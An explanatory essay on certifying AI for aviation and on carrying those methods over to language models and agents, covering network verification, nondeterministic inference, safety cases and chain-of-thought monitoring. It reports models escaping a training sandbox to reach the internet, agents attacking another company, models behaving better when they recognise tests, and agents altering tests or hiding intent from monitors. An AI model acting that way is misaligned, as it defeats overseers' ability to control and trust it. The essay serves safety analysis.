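The first ballot on the industry standard ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft in October 2026, with a new target of 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027, so EASA's draft guidance on that technique is ahead of the standard.

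The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, is a plan, not a set of requirements. It separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which changes in service, and proposes starting with low-risk uses to gain experience. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* quotes the FAA's summary of the problem, that "the implementation is learned, rather than designed". The FAA, EASA and the standards committee largely agree that the first designs admitted should be frozen models whose failure would be survivable, with a person still in charge.

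### Collision avoidance: a network with a written specification

Applicants can prove much more about a network if it replaces a function that people have already specified exactly. The best-known example comes from ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that the FAA developed. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* describes recent flights of a system for uncrewed aircraft built around ACAS X.

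Engineers produced the logic of ACAS X by optimisation. They wrote a model of how two aircraft are likely to move from one second to the next, and assigned costs: a very high one for a collision and much lower ones for alerting a pilot or reversing an instruction. For each situation s and each possible instruction a, a computer then calculated an expected total cost:

Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

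P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ comes next, the sum is over all possible next situations, and the minimum is over the instructions a′ available then. The computer worked backward from the moment the aircraft are closest. In flight, the system looks up its situation in the resulting table and gives the instruction with the lowest cost. The system learns nothing in service, and engineers can inspect every entry beforehand, as they can with a table of gains.

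The table for an early version of ACAS Xu, the variant for uncrewed aircraft, took up more than two gigabytes, too much for many avionics computers, so Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce it. A later set of 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, needed less than three megabytes.

A network that matches the table at every entry could still go wrong between entries. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that can prove a property for every input in a range. A much smaller example shows what makes this difficult. Suppose x and y lie between 0 and 1, and a network computes

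- h₁ = max(0, x − y)
- h₂ = max(0, y − x)
- output = h₁ + h₂

The aim is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Interval analysis bounds h₁ and h₂ separately between 0 and 1, so it gives an upper bound of 2 for the output. This bound is too loose because it does not account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ are never both positive. Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x is at least y, h₂ is zero and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. Otherwise, h₁ is zero and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1.

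Every neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Reluplex splits a neuron into cases only when it cannot make progress otherwise. It proved that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The proof took about eight hours of computing for 42 of the networks. For another property, Reluplex ran out of time on four networks, and for some others it found inputs that violated them.

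Proofs about a network's individual decisions do not show that aircraft will stay apart. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the ACAS Xu networks together with the movement of the aircraft over many decisions. They found starting positions from which the aircraft collided, even though they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that immediately follows the networks' advice and an intruder that flies straight ahead.

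### What verification tools can prove now

Tools have improved greatly since Reluplex. By 2025, the leading entrants in the annual competition for network verifiers could settle nearly all the standard ACAS Xu questions within a time limit of about two minutes each. α,β-CROWN, which had won every year since 2021, uses a graphics processor to calculate bounds on all the neurons in a layer at once, and splits neurons into cases only where the bounds are too loose. Recent competitions have also included VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million weights, more than 200 times as many as the 45 ACAS Xu networks combined.

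The number of weights is a misleading measure of progress, however. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, such as distance and speed, so a proof can cover a large block of real situations. VGG-16 has about 150,000 inputs, one for each colour of each pixel. Nobody can express "contains an aircraft" as a formula in 150,000 variables, so engineers prove the weaker claim that the answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Such a proof covers slight variations of one picture, but it does not establish that the original answer was right, or what happens when the aircraft turns and presents a different shape.

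The proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding on a real computer can make a network misclassify an input for which a verifier had declared it safe. An applicant would have to use a verifier that accounts for rounding on the target hardware, and would also have to qualify that verifier if its result replaced a required test.

Formal verification is promising for networks with a few physical inputs and a written specification. The first application for approval, however, was for a system that uses a camera, and applicants still have to rely mainly on test pictures to verify such systems.

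### Daedalean's traffic detector

PilotEye uses a camera and a neural network to find aircraft, birds and balloons that do not broadcast their position, and warns the pilot about them. Daedalean supplied the network. According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, the company's American partner Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, and EASA reviewed the product at the same time. AIN reports that the companies aimed for level C.

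Gouverneur explained in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025) that Daedalean collected data on flights over different regions of Europe and the United States, trained its network, verified it on separate data and then locked it before approval. The company planned to load improved versions during maintenance, and each would need its own test, probably on new pictures.

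The expected date of approval kept moving:

| When | Expected approval |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2023 |
| 2024 | End of 2024 or early 2025 |
| Mid-2025 | End of 2025 |

The dates come from Thurber's *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (2022), Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, and AIN. Avidyne's founder once told Aerospace Testing International that the target was "still certification this year", with some risk because the system was so new.

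By the summer of 2025, the project had passed two of the regulators' four audits and was starting the third. Usually, the first two audits cover plans and development, and the third covers verification. The companies had therefore spent three and a half years getting to the point where the regulators would examine the test evidence in detail. The regulators were partly inventing the process. Gouverneur told AOPA that nobody had begun a practical test of the new concepts before this project, and AOPA reported that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation.

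In January 2026, Destinus (2026) announced that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Aviation Week's *Destinus Acquires Perciv AI, Deepening Vertical Integration* (2026) describes the buyer as a missile and drone startup. Gouverneur became its head of military programmes. Destinus said that work on civil aviation would continue. In its announcement, it called Daedalean's technology "certified" but named no certificate, product or regulator. By October 2026, almost five years after the application, no approval for PilotEye appears to have been publicly announced.

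The delay could have a cause other than inadequate evidence, since a small company may run short of money or find better customers. Gouverneur had already described military buyers, who do not need civil certification, as a useful proving ground. But the application was for a frozen network at level C that only advises a pilot, which is about the easiest case that EASA, the FAA and the draft standard would accept.

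## Applying the approach to large general-purpose AI models

PilotEye's network only finds other aircraft in images. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and people use the same model to draft letters, write programs and ask about their health. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, browse the web or send messages, sometimes for hours without human involvement. Either would be very difficult to certify under the existing rules, but some of the obstacles are much easier to remove than others.

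### Seven conditions that certification relies on

| Condition | Conventional critical software | Language model or agent | Could engineers or lawmakers supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete specification | Requirements cover every function | Users bring tasks that nobody listed | Not for general use, only for narrow rules |
| Bounded domain | The applicant states the operating limits | Any text and, for many agents, any website | Only by narrowing the product |
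| Fixed configuration | One program with known constants | Fixed weights, but behaviour changes with what the model reads | Partly |
| Repeatable output | Normal | Rare on shared servers | Yes, at some cost in speed |
| Small enough to analyse | People and tools can examine all of it | Up to hundreds of billions of weights or more | Not with known methods |
| Safe fallback | A train stops or a reactor trips | Stopping doesn't undo finished actions | For some uses |
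| A regulator who can refuse | The FAA, EASA and others | The developer usually decides | Yes, by law |

A general-purpose model can't meet the first condition, even in principle, because it is useful for tasks that its developer never considered. If the developer could list every task and the correct response to each, the model would not be general-purpose. Developers do write down how they want a model to behave, but a tester can't derive a pass or a fail from "be helpful" as easily as from "keep the spoilers down unless the pilot has armed them". Narrower rules are easier to test, and a rule such as "never send data to an address outside this list" is precise enough for a small conventional program to enforce.

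A company can limit the domain by selling a narrower product. If a model only sorts maintenance reports into twenty categories, testers can collect representative reports and count the errors. An agent that works for hours on open-ended problems has no such limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and restored limited access.

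A developer can freeze a language model's weights and record the exact software, instructions and tools, but this does not fully fix the configuration, because the model still picks up new behaviour from its input. For example, if an agent keeps notes on its work and reads them back the next day, the notes change its behaviour, as the self-adjusting gain changed the X-15's, even though the weights stay the same. Erasing the notes after each task would solve this but make the agent less useful.

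Size is a practical obstacle, though it may be the least important one. The language model in the experiment below has 235 billion weights, about 1,700 times as many as the image network from the verification competitions. Even if a tool could analyse a model that large, engineers would still need a property to prove.

A safe fallback exists only while the harm can still be prevented. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI has built a control that halts the output of its research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. Someone must first give that command, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the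 activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that hour.

The Simplex architecture would require a monitor that checks each action before the agent takes it. Such monitors exist for agents, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, found that run-time monitoring was the only approach in its field with demonstrated production use. However, the guarantees of run-time monitoring cover only one step or a few. The review also cites an experiment in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safe result. This could happen if an agent cancels a passenger's flight, which is allowed, and the monitor then blocks an excessive payment for the new one, leaving the passenger without a flight.

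The last condition depends on politics. OpenAI (2026) maps its practices to California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code for general-purpose models. Neither regime requires developers to get approval before release, although the European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn afterwards. China requires public chatbots to pass an assessment and register before launch, but the assessment mostly concerns their output.

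In November 2026, OpenAI admitted staff from four outside organisations as "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objected that their access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The assessors' job is to investigate and report, so OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

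### Why identical prompts give different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the program that runs it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so identical prompts should give identical answers, but on most servers the answers still differ.

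The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, each step gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He published in September 2025, showed that many engineers were mostly wrong about why the order varied. They had attributed it to graphics processors doing thousands of additions at once and finishing them unpredictably. When He ran the same large matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last bit.

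The number of other people using the server varies. To save time, a server collects requests from several users and processes them together as a batch. With a large batch, each core of the processor can do a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up their partial results. The order of addition therefore depends on how many requests arrived at about the same time. Repeating the entire batch would give the same answers, but a single user has no control over the rest of the batch. Other users can therefore change the result of a calculation, whereas on a multicore aircraft computer other programs could change how long it took.

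Tiny numerical differences can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally probable. Horace He gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Because a model chooses each token based on the ones before it, answers tend to keep diverging once they differ.

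He made the order of addition the same for every batch size by rewriting the three operations in the model that involve long sums. The hardest was the one that relates each token to the earlier ones, where the usual software splits a sum into a number of pieces that depends on the load. He fixed the size of the pieces instead, so a sum of 1,000 terms always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the new software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

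The repeatable software was slower. In a test of 1,000 requests on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. Little effort had gone into optimising it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers of other software soon adopted the idea. The repeatability does not extend to a different processor or software version, but a certified system would keep both unchanged.

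### Why repeatable output is still not predictable

An applicant could therefore make a language model's output repeatable and limit its running time by capping the number of tokens. The model would then be deterministic in both senses. But a repeatable test result holds only for the exact prompt tested. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens, so testers can never try more than a negligible share of them.

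Engineers can't test every input to a flight control program either, but they can reason about the inputs between those they test. If the elevator command is right at 100 metres per second and at 101, and the equations between them are smooth, it is right at 100.5. This reasoning doesn't work for text. "Delete the old backups" and "Don't delete the old backups" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, and two phrasings that mean the same to a person may lead a model to do different things. An agent's prompts also include web pages and files that change from day to day, so the exact input may never recur.

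Repeatability can even help an attacker, because a malicious prompt that works once will work every time on every copy of the system. If the output varied, the same prompt might fail on a later attempt.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, is the most ambitious attempt to apply the older approach to AI. It proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may concern a probability, for example that the chance of an unacceptable outcome is at most ε. The AI system can be of any size and hard to understand if it has to supply a proof with each plan, because a much smaller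 program can check the proof.

Critics mostly attack the world model. Andrew Dickson argued later in 2024 that nobody can model biology or human behaviour well enough to prove anything strong about an AI system's effects on people. The difficulty is easy to express in numbers. Let δ be the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

chance of an unacceptable outcome ≤ ε + δ

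If ε is 10⁻⁹ and δ is 10⁻³, the total is about 10⁻³, and a better proof will not reduce it. Littlewood and Rushby had to add a similar term for doubt when they multiplied the probabilities of two channels.

Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be accurate if it is pessimistic. A battery model that overstates how fast the battery heats up can still support a proof that a charging plan is safe. This works where the physics is well understood and the unacceptable outcome is easy to define. It is much less convincing for an agent that gives people advice, since nobody has a pessimistic model of what the advice will lead them to do.

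*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that agents should learn their world models instead of relying on people to write them. An agent would refine a predictive model as it worked and use it to build a simplified symbolic version that tools can analyse. Researchers have already built learned models whose error can be measured, so part of this is feasible. But if the world model keeps changing in service, the basis of the proof changes too, and a regulator would object as they would to any other component that learns online.

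The British government's research agency ARIA put £59 million into the idea. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was to build a common language for world models and specifications, along with software to check the proofs. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme's original aim was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced a change of course. General-purpose models had improved faster than the programme's leaders expected, and they thought it more likely than not that they would select no team for the stage meant to develop special AI systems. The revised programme builds tools with which "fleets of AI agents" can produce formally verified products, so its proofs now concern what an AI system makes rather than how it behaves.

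### Safety cases written by the developer

A safety case requires less than a proof. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case resembles the argument Holloway and Graydon reconstructed for DO-178C, except that the developer must write the argument for its own product. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

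OpenAI adopted the idea after two incidents. In July 2026, its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 20 September, a model in training used a gap in the network settings to reach the internet, and OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

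OpenAI's guidelines contain several measures that an aviation auditor would recognise. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists reviews of the training data, repeated attempts to break out of the test environment, and records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a training run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

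One of the outside assessments gives a better idea of what such an argument looks like. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces four claims that Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, will examine in OpenAI's models:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
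4. If a model did reason about subversion, monitors would detect it.

The second claim assumes that the software behaves the same in a test as in service. Butler and Finelli could take this for granted because a flight control program can't recognise a test. Language models sometimes recognise one, and OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track how often. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, then 46,000 tests without a failure no longer support a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, because the tests don't resemble real use. The argument then has to rely more on the other three claims.

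In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement, but he worries that they rely on listing the risks, presumably because a more capable model might do something that isn't on the list. He doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. An aircraft manufacturer can list hazards using decades of accident reports, while the developer of a new model has a few months of experience with the previous one.

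Safety cases have also failed in aviation. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the companies and officials who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. The usual protection against this is an independent assessor with the power to refuse approval. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now uses safety cases and accepts that they slow its releases. But the power to veto a release belongs to OpenAI's own managers, and the company loses money when they use it. They may still use it, since OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its authority.

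### Keeping a model's written reasoning informative

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found in 2025 that its models often openly stated plans to misbehave, according to a copy of its post on the personal site mbgsec (2025). OpenAI also warned that strongly supervising the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave.

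Suppose an agent has to make a program pass its tests. It can repair the program or alter the tests. If it writes "I'll alter the tests", a monitor can catch it. Now suppose the developer also uses the monitor in training and gives the agent a lower score for such sentences. The agent can then raise its score by repairing the program, as the developer intended, or by altering the tests without writing about it, in which case the monitor no longer reports anything.

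OpenAI's guidelines say that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning when they score it in training. This is the closest parallel in AI to a language subset, because the developer gives up a way to improve the product so that people can still check it. Like a coding rule, this restriction needs enforcing. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concerns several OpenAI models whose graders had read the reasoning by mistake. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

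The parallel is imperfect because banning recursion makes the calculation of stack depth logically valid, whereas a chain of thought is useful only to the extent that the model relies on it. A model might reach a decision through its internal computation and write something else. The best reply to this concern is that hard problems take more steps than a model can do internally, so it has to use the text as working memory.

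OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. Most of this evidence came from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's overall alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI thought the risk of evasion might be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the point about working memory. Still, monitorability fell even though OpenAI calls preserving it a core goal, so keeping graders away from the reasoning is evidently not enough.

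Design changes could make this worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, in which data passes through the same layers of the network several times, so the model can do more of its work between one written word and the next. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies going further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

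There are some early steps toward applying this approach to large AI models. OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests so that other developers can report comparable results. In a later proposal, described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), its leaders suggest that developers should have to prove their safeguards adequate before a model passes an agreed capability limit, and that the criteria for the first limit should focus on monitorability. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce these requirements. The extra computing needed for monitoring seems manageable. OpenAI estimates that it adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which is far less than the difference between level D and level A software.

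### Letting an untrusted model write code that others check

Developers can also use a language model to write ordinary aircraft software without installing the model on the aircraft. In September 2026, EASA told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". DO-178C already treats compilers this way. The model can then be as large, variable and hard to understand as any other, since the regulator approves the code it writes.

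"Fully and independently" is a demanding condition. If a model writes the spoiler routine, people still have to verify it as thoroughly as if a programmer had written it. If the same model also writes the low-level requirements and the tests, one misreading of the high-level requirement may appear in all three, which will then agree with each other despite the error. The Knight and Leveson experiment suggests that using a second model would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

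Making code cheaper to write would save little on its own. ARIA cites a 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, work that would have taken a person 2 to 17 weeks, or at most 680 hours. At the rate of the Brazilian fly-by-wire project, 16,000 lines of level A software would take about 25,600 hours. The two kinds of software are very different, but the comparison suggests that most of the money spent on level A software goes towards establishing that the code is correct.

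Proofs could reduce that cost too, because a proof that is very hard to find can be easy to check. Languages such as Dafny and Lean let a programmer state what a routine must do and supply a proof, and the checker rejects any proof with a gap, whoever or whatever wrote it. Two research groups measured how well language models did this in 2025:

| Benchmark | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verina, 189 problems in Lean | Write correct code | 61.4% |
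| | Write a correct and complete specification | 51.0% |
| | Write a valid proof | 3.6% |
| Vericoding, 12,504 specifications | Write code and proof for a given specification, in Dafny | 82% |
| | The same, in Rust with the Verus checker | 44% |
| | The same, in Lean | 27% |

The Verina figures are for the best general-purpose model that Verina's developers tried, with one attempt per task. Today's models would surely do better. The Vericoding team noted that the success rate on an older set of Dafny problems had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. In early 2026, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, reported that Claude had rewritten the widely used compression library zlib in Lean, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original.

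The specification deserves more attention than the proof rate, because a failed proof does no harm. The checker rejects it and the model tries again. A wrong specification gets through. Suppose somebody specifies the spoiler routine as "if the pilot has not armed the spoilers, `deploy` is false". This line meets it:

```c
deploy = false;
```

The proof is valid but trivial, and the spoilers never rise. The property de Moura reported has the same weakness, because a program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. Suppose a project has 1,000 routines, of which the model at first fails to prove 50, and 10 have a wrong specification. The 50 failures use some computing time, while up to ten faulty routines enter service with a proof attached.

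*Toward Safe LLM Agents* found the same weakness when models translate ordinary language into formal statements. The statements are usually well formed but often don't mean what the original meant, and the review warns of false assurance. Reviewers can catch some of these errors by asking whether an obviously useless program would meet the specification, as `deploy = false` does above. If a function should have only one acceptable output for each input, they can also check that the specification allows only one. Someone who understands the aircraft still has to read the specification, just as someone had to read the first abstract model for line 14 in Paris.

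This route won't work for some functions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that a physicist could typically write a program for steering a rocket, but not one that recognises their mother the way they do. An AI system may likewise be able to turn only part of what it has learned into code that people can verify. That part probably includes collision avoidance advice and trip logic, but not finding a grey aircraft against a grey cloud. An applicant who needs that last function still has to certify a trained network.
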